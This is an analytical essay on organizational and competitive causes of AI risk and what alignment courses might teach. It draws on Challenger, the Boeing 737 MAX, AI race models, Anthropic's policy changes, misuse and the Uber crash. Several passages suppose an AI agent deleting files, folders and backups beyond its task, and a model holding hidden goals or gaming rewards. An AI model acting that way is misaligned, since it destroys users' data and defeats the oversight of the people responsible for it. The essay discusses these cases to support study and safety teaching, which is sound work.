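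The engineers who objected the night before the launch had repeatedly certified the boosters as fit to fly. Some of their charts came from presentations that had supported earlier launches. They asked for a limit of 53°F, but their own data suggested that the rings would hold at 30°F and had caused problems at 75°F. NASA demanded quantitative evidence for every recommendation, and by that standard their case was weak. Vaughan adds that managers who believed the launch was unsafe could have waited until the afternoon, when the temperature was forecast to be above 40°F.

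The two explanations call for different remedies. If the main fault was that bad news did not reach the top, NASA needed better channels for it. But with better channels alone, more senior people would have seen the same unconvincing charts if the fault lay in what NASA counted as proof. Vaughan suggests that engineers' hunches should have been enough to stop a launch, though never to approve one.

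Some evidence supports both Vaughan's account and the commission's. Mulloy had waived a formal restriction on launches six times in a row, and his superiors didn't know that the restriction existed. A waiver is a procedure, which fits Vaughan's picture of people who followed the rules, but his superiors' ignorance fits the commission's account. The teleconference supports both too. When a NASA manager asked if anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. The engineers in Utah didn't know that the senior NASA decision-maker in Alabama had been listing people to call to cancel the launch, and he didn't know that they still objected.

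*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies and argues that each generation of models that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter evidence about the next. At the tester's company, this might begin when an agent deletes a file, which does no harm because there is a copy. The team records it as a known quirk. Two versions later the agent deletes whole folders, and the team compares this with the last version rather than with the original rule against deleting anything.

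### Organizations that rarely fail

Some organizations run dangerous systems for years with very few errors. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began studying these "high-reliability organizations" in the 1980s. Later researchers credited their success to five practices, which Dietterich sets out in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019):

- They study every mistake and near miss, and if there are none they suspect that they are not looking hard enough.
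- They employ people with different kinds of expertise, so that somebody will question the obvious explanation.
- A small group always keeps track of what the system is actually doing.
- Teams practise dealing with surprises.
- Anyone can halt operations, and news of an anomaly goes to the whole organization instead of up a fixed path.

The last of these might have helped NASA, where Lucas kept quiet because Aldrich was not in his reporting line.

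Dietterich argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve this kind of reliability. His example is face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events. It found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about nine in ten alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could cope with this if staff checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the errors. But an officer has no time to check an alarm from his body camera while he faces someone he believes to be armed.

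He also wants AI systems to monitor the people around them for overconfidence and complacency, and to have the power to stop work. This would make the AI's own goals matter more, because a company would need to know that the AI was not stopping work, or failing to stop it, for some purpose of its own.

### What a collection of disasters cannot show

All this research has a problem with how it chooses its cases. If a thousand organizations rush their work and ten of them suffer a disaster, an investigator who studies those ten will find rushing in every one, but nobody investigates the other 990. To learn how dangerous rushing is, she would have to compare the disaster rate among all thousand with the rate among organizations that take their time.

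Barkett and colleagues chose the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing crashes because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that these cases show how normalization of deviance works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found it in all five of the industries covered. If it is that common, many organizations must live with it for years without a catastrophe.

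Research on high-reliability organizations has the opposite bias, because it studies organizations that succeeded. To attribute their success to the five practices, researchers would also need to know how many organizations followed them and failed anyway. NASA followed a practice similar to one of the five, making its launch reviews deliberately adversarial to expose weak reasoning. On the night before the Challenger launch, this helped defeat the engineers who rightly opposed launching.

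A clean record is also poor evidence of safety. Mulloy pointed out that NASA had flown successfully 24 times under its existing launch criteria. But even if each flight had carried a one in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would have had a better than one in three chance of 24 safe flights in a row. AI companies are in a similar position with the rare, severe failures they most want to avoid. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll et al.) acknowledges that the absence of accidents doesn't prove that all is well.

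Barkett and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require waiting for a disaster. A company that is learning should revise its published safety policies in response to new information about safety, while one that is normalizing deviance should loosen them in response to competitors' moves. The test would be hard to score, since a rival's new model might also bring new information about safety. Nobody has run it yet, and until somebody does, the resignations of safety researchers and the rewritten policies are consistent with either explanation, as Barkett and colleagues concede.

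Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI companies know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. The companies employ large safety teams, and some publicize the risks themselves. But Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness is not enough when the organization's structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

### Why a company cannot install a safety culture

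In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and his co-authors warn companies against trying to order a safety culture into existence with a slogan and a training day. They follow Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often treat culture like an operating system to install. A good culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the effect of such an objection depends on whether the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss when safety requires it.

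Appointing an official critic can fail for the same reason. In team experiments, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was insincere or the others saw it as a formality. A critic also needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

Outside pressure partly shaped NASA's culture. To win funding after the Moon landings, its leaders promised Congress that frequent flights would cover much of the shuttle's cost. Vaughan explains that engineers then knew the schedule mattered without being told. A workshop on speaking up would not have removed that pressure. After the Challenger disaster, NASA repaired the joint, replaced managers and tightened its rules, but Vaughan wrote in 1997 that many of the organizational causes remained. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven after a piece of foam damaged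 its wing. Columbia Magazine notes that the investigators' findings were similar to those on Challenger.

Software companies have had more success with a narrower problem, keeping large websites running. Their engineers set a limit in advance on how much failure they will tolerate, and when a service exceeds it, they delay new features. Managers can overrule the engineers, but doing so is deliberately difficult and leads to a formal review. Kroll and his co-authors think the method works because leaders commit to it before they are under pressure to launch.

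The practices companies use to prevent downtime may not transfer well to the dangers that alignment researchers worry about. A company can measure downtime by the minute and loses money from it, but a hidden goal in a model is hard to detect and may cost the company nothing until it does great harm. Kroll and his co-authors conclude that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulators.

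### What a student could learn to do

These writers come closest to discussing teaching when Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies include normalization of deviance in staff training. Kroll and colleagues cite research in which team training substantially improved safety when it helped people get past hierarchy and rigid roles. That evidence comes from teams that already work together, so its value for students is uncertain. A course could still base some graded exercises on this material.

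Courses could teach students to read incident reports. Using the Challenger testimony, students could write down what each person knew at each hour, leaving out anything that came to light later. They could then decide whether each warning never reached the people it was meant for or reached them but did not persuade them. Comparing sources would also teach students to be wary of official reports. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Vaughan says that some engineers did favour it, and that the commission took testimony only from those who were opposed.

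A harder exercise is to design a protected channel for the tester who saw the agent delete files. In the outline from Barkett and colleagues, she sends a written objection to people outside the chain of managers who are under pressure to release, and somebody has to answer it in writing. Two additions draw on the Challenger disaster. The chair of the release meeting should ask each person by name for a view, because silence misled everyone in 1986. The company should also decide in advance how much evidence is enough to delay a release, and this should be less than the amount needed to approve one.

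Students should then look for ways the design could fail. For example, the person who receives objections might own shares in the company, or too many objections might arrive for anyone to read them properly. A premortem, in which team members imagine that the release has already gone badly and each explains why, makes it easier to voice doubts. A new graduate will rarely have the authority to set up a channel for objections, but she may well have to use one, or notice that her employer has none.

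She can use it well only if she also understands models. The strength of her objection depends on whether the deletions were a fluke or a sign of something the agent learned in training, and on what further test could distinguish the two. Without that knowledge, she would be like Boisjoly, convinced that something was wrong but unable to say how likely a failure was.

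## Race incentives and weak outside oversight

Suppose the tester's company accepts her objection and holds the agent back until it stops deleting files. A rival can release its own agent that month and win the customers. The careful company then loses money, and shops use an agent that nobody held back. A race incentive is a reward for moving faster than rivals, which puts anyone who is cautious at a disadvantage when their rivals are not.

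Some critics conclude that solving alignment for one model would not affect this competition. They are writing for researchers, companies and policymakers, so applying their argument to courses is again an inference.

### Two laboratories and one prize

Invented numbers make the argument easier to check. Two laboratories compete for a market worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both are cautious, or both hasty, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it wins nine times in ten. Each hasty laboratory also adds an independent 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the market for both. These are the average payoffs:

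| | B is cautious | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 8, B gets 72 |
| A is hasty | A gets 72, B gets 8 | A gets 32, B gets 32 |

If B is cautious, A gets 72 from haste and 50 from caution. If B is hasty, A gets 32 from haste and 8 from caution. A therefore does better with haste whatever B does, and the same goes for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 32 and a 36% chance of disaster, although both would prefer the 50 from mutual caution.

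Several assumptions produce the result, and changing any of them can undo it:

- Haste brings a big lead. If a lone hasty laboratory won only 55% of the time, caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did.
- The danger is moderate. If each hasty laboratory added a 50% chance of disaster, caution would become the best reply to caution, and two laboratories that trusted each other could both hold back.
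- Nobody punishes haste. A certain fine of 25 would make caution the better choice in every case.
- The laboratories choose once and cannot make a binding agreement.
- Neither gets anything from the other's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model from 2016 that calls this attitude enmity. A laboratory with no enmity would be as happy for its rival to win as to win itself, so it would gain nothing by cutting safety.

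Published models build in similar assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, assumes that safe development costs more and takes longer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whether the players face a dilemma depends on the size of the danger. In a single round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, so there is no dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players average 59 each, while two unsafe players average 68 each before accounting for their accumulated chance of losing everything. Mutual caution yields more only if that chance exceeds about 13%, so people who disagree about the danger may also disagree about whether there is a dilemma.

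### A fuller model of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories as choosing how fast to develop AI, rather than choosing between caution and haste. Three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. In the main scenario, racing laboratories devote half their computing power to capabilities and get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint earnings would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

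The model also gives the price at which a laboratory will accept delay. Under the common rule, one more month is worthwhile if it lowers the accumulated risk by at least r, the monthly cost of waiting for the reward. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain. The first term is N times r because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second term comes from the contest for the prize. With three laboratories, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the total is about 8.3%. A month's delay must therefore do 33 times as much good before a racing laboratory will accept it.

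In Gan's model, laboratories respond to a cautious rival less strongly than those in the table. When one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound every laboratory, so caution by one laboratory helps but is far from enough.

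None of this is evidence that real laboratories are racing, because Gan assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose κ to produce that behaviour. The starting figure of 75% comes from another group's worked example. Starting from 25% instead shrinks the gap between racing and the common rule from 69 percentage points to 21.

### What solving alignment would change

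If both laboratories had a perfect alignment method that was free and did not slow them down, the table would no longer include any risk of disaster. Both would still choose haste, but each would get 50, the same as if both were cautious. The race would continue but do no harm, provided misalignment was the only danger. If only one laboratory had the method, its rival would still choose haste and add its 20% chance of disaster.

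A method that halves the risk of haste makes it less dangerous for both sides to be hasty, but it also makes haste more tempting, because the gain from haste against a cautious rival rises from 22 to 31. Gan similarly finds that when safety research becomes more productive, laboratories race faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose development can run ahead of safety research. When the firms are level with each other, both can pause while development is only slightly ahead of safety research, and race once the gap is large. But even if safety research moves almost as fast as development can, both firms may still always race.

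Krueger goes further and warns that progress on alignment can make matters worse for a time, a problem he calls a "ditch of danger". The total risk could rise if safer systems are deployed more widely. For example, if one deployment carries a 10% risk of disaster, a new method might cut that risk to 4% and lead four companies to find the system good enough to use. If the four risks are independent, the chance that all four deployments go well is 0.96⁴, or about 85%, so the total risk has risen from 10% to about 15%.

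The outcome depends on how many more companies deploy the system. With two deployments, the total risk would be just under 8%, lower than before. If all four companies use the same model with the same hidden flaw, they may fail together. If they always fail together, the total risk is only 4%, but each failure affects all four. Krueger gave no data on how deployment responds to better alignment, so his argument shows only that total risk could rise.

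He also doubts that complete success would be enough. He argues that if everybody woke up a thousand times cleverer tomorrow, laws and customs would be inadequate, because people would exploit flaws that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. AI that faithfully served each user might have a similar effect, and AI that served only its developer would give one company extreme power. If he is right, even a perfect method would not make the race harmless.

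### What the word "alignment" leaves out

The AI Objectives Institute, a research organization, thinks such problems are neglected partly because of vocabulary. In its essay on six different problems called "alignment", Grietzer (2024) argues that talk of a single alignment problem encourages people to reduce all six to one without defending the choice. The main example is what the institute calls the Berkeley Model, the view that an AI that has learned human values will bring about a good future and one that hasn't will try to take over. On this view, markets and governments need no separate attention, because one technical success would solve their problems too.

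Grietzer replies that learning human values is neither clearly necessary nor clearly sufficient. People treat their friends well without fully knowing what those friends want from life, and an AI could understand human values without caring about them. An AI product's effects also depend on how its model combines with other software, an interface and users' habits. The economy affects which products companies build. Peter Eckersley, the institute's late founder, feared that markets would favour powerful profit-maximizing systems that harm the public good, though such systems might do exactly what their owners want.

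Grietzer doesn't dismiss technical work. A company needs at least a little control over an AI for it to serve the profit motive, Grietzer argues, and focusing only on present harms can keep people from noticing more technical dangers. The essay's weakness is that it offers no evidence that the word has misled anyone, and Grietzer admits that the Berkeley Model had already lost influence among technical researchers. The essay is also about the field rather than its courses. Still, a teacher could easily test the complaint by asking students which of the six problems each week's method is supposed to solve.

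### A regulator that relied on the manufacturer

A government could impose the fine missing from the table, but only if its regulators know what companies are doing. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an experienced regulator can fail at this. In 2011, under pressure from a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor made it push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

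American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the regulator but draw their salaries from the manufacturer. The House transport committee investigated the crashes and reported in 2020 that this arrangement had weakened the FAA's oversight. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development without important FAA officials knowing. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play the software down, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model.

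Students who study the goals of MCAS might learn that it relied on one sensor, but not that Boeing was in a hurry or that the FAA was poorly informed. Delegation isn't necessarily a mistake. The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, and a regulator may struggle to hire enough people who understand each new design. The same difficulty arises with AI, since a developer usually knows far more about its model than anyone outside. The FAA at least had the power to ground the aircraft, and eventually did.

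### A dropped pledge and a voluntary accord

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge that had not depended on what its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

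Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, both for models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as long as safety requires, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are safe, it will delay until it matches their safety. In a close race against a careless rival, the situation in the table, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Four revisions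 between April and July did not add a firmer promise for that case.

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. A member of Anthropic's staff points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post that accompanied the rewrite, that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Anthropic's reasoning follows the table closely, but Gan's model partly contradicts it, because in that model a pause by one laboratory makes the world somewhat safer. Gan leaves out the safety research that Anthropic says it would lose, so the model doesn't settle the matter. The rewrite also resembles the warning sign that Barkett and colleagues proposed, which is a company loosening its safety policy because of its competitors. Anthropic would reply that the safest policy depends partly on what competitors do.

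Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it is not binding either. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor, and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. An auditor who hopes to keep a company's business could therefore face some of the same pressure as the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA.

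Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. It could still reduce the danger if audits made companies take more care. In the model, if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the laboratories would respond by racing faster. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance to about 4%.

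In early December the companies agreed with the government to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they don't add a penalty for it.

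### How alignment research can make caution cheaper

Some alignment methods change how much ground a laboratory loses by being cautious, so the claim that alignment leaves competition untouched is too simple. A cautious laboratory falls behind because its checks take time. If researchers invented a test that finds hidden goals in a day instead of three months, it would lose little ground. If a lone hasty rival would win only 55% of the time, as in the first variation on the table, both laboratories do better by being cautious. A method that makes hasty releases less dangerous, by contrast, gives laboratories more reason to be hasty. Both methods are alignment research, and a student needs to understand how they work to tell which effect each is likely to have.

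Better tests could also help laboratories trust one another. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if the company has strong evidence that they are careful. The two laboratories in the table could sensibly agree to slow down only if each could check on the other.

Krueger is less hopeful about the cost. He dislikes the phrase "alignment tax", a common name for the extra cost of making a system aligned, because it suggests that a developer can pay just once. The phrase also leaves out the cost of knowing that the system is safe. He expects human oversight to become more expensive as AI gets faster, because an organization needs weeks to discuss results and reach a decision, while an AI acting alone might take milliseconds.

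### Laboratories that hold back anyway

Laboratories have sometimes been cautious when the table suggests they would not be. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using each new one for research on its successors. Other pauses in 2026 followed incidents, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the setbacks "costly delays". Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before his announcement.

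This counts against any model in which laboratories care only about the prize. Caution may also help a laboratory compete. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice after those recruits told them why they had turned them down. He calls this a race to the top. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

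The delays are short compared with the 51 months that Gan's common rule would add, and it is too early to tell whether rivals will slow down in response. Amodei does not rely on voluntary caution. Scripps News reports that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or other outside organizations, and for measures to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

### Whether this belongs in an alignment course

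A teacher could accept the whole argument about competition and still leave it to a policy course. Students can study aviation law or the White House accord without understanding reward functions, and a new alignment researcher will have little influence over either. Studying them also takes time away from technical work. If a programme offers both courses and tells students what each one leaves out, the division is reasonable.

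It works less well for questions about particular methods, since a policy student may not know whether a new technique makes it easier for a laboratory to be cautious or more tempting to rush. An alignment course could cover this in one session by having students take a method they have just learned and change the numbers in the table. For example, requiring a person to approve every command an agent gives lowers the chance of disaster but slows the laboratory down. Students would estimate both effects, then work out whether a laboratory would still use the method if its rival did not.

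## Operators, misuse and the setting of use

Even a laboratory that developed its agent without time pressure would have to hand it over to people the laboratory doesn't control. A shop might give the agent far more access than it needs, and a fraudster might subscribe under a false name. Whoever runs a deployed AI system is its operator. EU law calls such an organization a deployer and gives it some duties of its own.

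Several researchers argue that nobody can assess safety from the model alone, because it depends so much on operators and users. They are writing about research, testing and policy, so applying their argument to courses is again an inference.

### One email and two senders

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply this argument to misuse. It has three steps:

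1. Whether an output does harm depends on the setting in which somebody uses it.
2. Somebody who intends harm can keep that setting from the model.
3. The model therefore can't reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and most defences against misuse have to be somewhere else.

One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Suppose the shop asks a model for an email telling a customer that her parcel is on hold and that she must click a link and confirm her address by six o'clock. A fraudster asks for the same email and, after the model has written it, adds a link to a fake page that collects card numbers, so nothing in his request reveals the fraud.

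The model can do little about this problem. Suppose it receives 10,000 of these requests, 100 of them from fraudsters. If it refuses them all, it stops 100 fraudsters and turns away 9,900 honest senders. If it refuses half at random, it stops about 50 fraudsters and turns away about 4,950 honest senders. Whatever share it refuses, it turns away about 99 honest senders for every fraudster. Better training wouldn't improve this ratio, because nothing in the requests distinguishes fraudsters from honest senders.

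Other parties have information that the model lacks. The customer's email provider can check where the link leads and block addresses on its blacklist. The company that runs the model can look at an account's whole history. An account that has written delivery notices in the name of twelve different shops looks suspicious, even if each notice looks normal. Narayanan and Kapoor think that reviewing accounts afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model, though they acknowledged there was no reliable evidence on how well such reviews were working.

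Their argument is weaker when applied to careless criminals. Fraudsters can hide their purpose, but some will ask outright for an email that steals card numbers, and a model can refuse them without inconveniencing anyone else. The argument is also weaker for agents, which have access to more context than a chatbot does. An agent asked to build the fake page, send the emails and sort the card numbers has information about the whole scheme. The fraudster could split the job between several accounts, but that takes more effort and skill.

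### Where to put the safeguard

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the subject consented. They added, however, that many developers block their models from generating any nude images and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

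The correction means that a safeguard can belong in the model even when the model has no information about the setting, provided that a blanket refusal does little harm compared with the harm it prevents. If one request in 100 is malicious, refusing all 100 is worthwhile when one misuse does more than 99 times as much harm as one unnecessary refusal. The harm from misused delivery notices probably falls below that threshold, though the harm from detailed advice on growing a dangerous virus might exceed it.

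This calculation assumes that a refusal prevents the harm, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt for biological weapons. They point out that the information is already online and that the hard part is the laboratory work, where most questions look like ordinary biology. To be sure of giving no help, a model would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. But a safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't block all help, and each new model may add more or less to what is already online.

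In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting of use. He says that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements ruling one out don't help. He can accept that harm depends on the setting and that criminals hide the setting, but he denies the unstated premise that a remedy belongs wherever the harm is decided. For example, manufacturers fit childproof caps to pill bottles at the factory, even though the danger depends on who opens the bottle.

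The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say aligning models isn't useless. They treat useful measures at the model as exceptions to a rule that O'Keefe doesn't think exists. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) supports him by recommending that controls on training data, the model and the surrounding system be used together, because each fails in a different way.

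Some measures give a system the context it lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and releasing them only to users with suitable verified credentials, such as a post at a research institute. This could work for virology, where few people have a good reason to ask, but it would do little about the delivery notice, because almost anyone may have a good reason to write an email.

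The essay by Narayanan and Kapoor gives only limited support to the critique of alignment courses, because it is mainly about misuse. They say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. When an agent is misaligned, the troublesome goal is in the model itself, where a researcher might find it, rather than in the mind of someone hiding their purpose from the model.

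Some students on technical courses reach a similar conclusion. In *Does Safe AI mean nothing bad can ever happen?*, the blogger l3ragio reports that a discussion group on BlueDot's technical course decided that safe AI "is not a property of a model". This is only one group's account, but it shows that students can take a technical course without coming to believe that safety is a property of a model.

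### What a standard reading misses

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a standard reading in the field, a 2016 paper whose lead author was Dario Amodei. It defines an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It then sorts safety problems by where the technical design went wrong. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compare three of these problems with real cases:

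- Safe exploration means letting a system learn by trial without doing harm. Tesla and Uber both collected data for their driving systems on public roads. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver was able to override the system, a safeguard that researchers call safe interruptibility. He relied on the automation so heavily that he wasn't ready to use it.
- Avoiding negative side effects usually means stopping an agent from damaging things its designer forgot to mention. Netflix exposed customers' viewing records in a public contest to improve its recommendations, and faced a lawsuit over privacy. The harm came from the company's decision about data, not from anything an agent did.
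- Scalable oversight means supervising a system when checking its work is too expensive to do often. A Texas cancer centre invested $62 million over five years in an adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the adviser relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Then a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer on the evidence of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, and Watson did not change its recommendations.

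Raji and Dobbe accept that the standard vocabulary captures some of what went wrong. They say it misses everyday engineering mistakes, the interests of people other than the designer, and how safeguards fail when people don't use them.

The paper's evidence is thin. The paper presents itself as an initial investigation and uses cases chosen to match problems on the list. Watson is also a weak example of an accident, because the project closed before any doctor trusted it enough to use on patients. In the Uber case, the paper reports that investigators officially blamed the company's safety culture, but their findings were more mixed.

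### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, set out the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

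| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften a crash, and to rely on the driver instead |
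| About 1 | The driver looked up |
| 0.02 | She began to steer |

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It attributed several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests. It had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and rarely checked its drivers' behaviour even though it could. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk.

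Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, calls that order of blame highly surprising, because the NTSB agreed that people lose vigilance when they monitor automation. The NTSB's own chairman described the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

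### Who absorbs the blame

A person in the safety driver's position can become what Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame when an automated system fails, although she had limited control over it.

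One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane themselves. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. The pilots reacted wrongly to a problem they should have been able to fix. French investigators listed gaps in training and the aircraft's feedback to the pilots among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Before the crash, Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

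Blame for an accident doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered nothing, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer.

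The safety driver in Tempe only partly fits the idea. Soon after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. A year later, prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, although it had sent her out alone with the Volvo's automatic braking switched off. But she was partly to blame, because she could have stopped the car and was watching television instead.

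An engineer who must approve every command an agent gives could end up in the same position. If she approves 400 commands a day and the 317th deletes the shop's backups, the log will show that she approved it. Human approval is an obvious safeguard to propose in an alignment course, and a student who had read Elish would ask how long the engineer has for each command and whether she can tell what it will do. Elish's article is on the reading list of H2O's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an online casebook, so some students do read it, though perhaps in a different kind of course.

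### Misuse, error and design

Harm in the setting of use can come from deliberate misuse, honest error or bad system design, and each calls for a different remedy. The email can illustrate all three:

- The fraudster who steals card numbers is misusing the model deliberately. The remedy is to block him, trace him or make the fraud unprofitable.
- A shop employee who sends the delivery notice to the wrong 5,000 customers has made an honest error. A confirmation screen showing the number of recipients might have caught it.
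- A marketing tool that invents deadlines because its developer trained it to get clicks is badly designed. Its users may be honest and careful, and customers will still be misled until somebody changes the tool.

The marketing tool is also a case of outer misalignment, because its reward function counts clicks but not honesty. An alignment course would prepare a student well for this problem but much less well for the confirmation screen.

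Real cases often mix these causes. Watching television at the wheel is worse than an honest error, but the safety driver meant no harm. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Designers should expect typical mistakes. One way to judge such a case is to ask whether most people in the same job would sooner or later do the same thing. If they would, firing the driver won't prevent the next accident.

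### Three levels of evaluation

Testing only the model would miss the employee's wrong mailing list and the engineer's 400 approvals. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose evaluating AI at three levels, each covering more of the system's surroundings. They based the scheme partly on Leveson's system safety. The table applies the levels to their example of misinformation and to the shop's agent.

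| Level | Misinformation | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the system tend to produce false statements? | Does the agent delete files it should keep? |
| Human interaction | Do those statements mislead people, given who they are and how clearly the product labels its output? | Do engineers notice a dangerous command before they approve it? |
| Systemic impact | Does the public lose trust in shared sources of information? | Do hundreds of shops that use the same agent lose data in the same week? |

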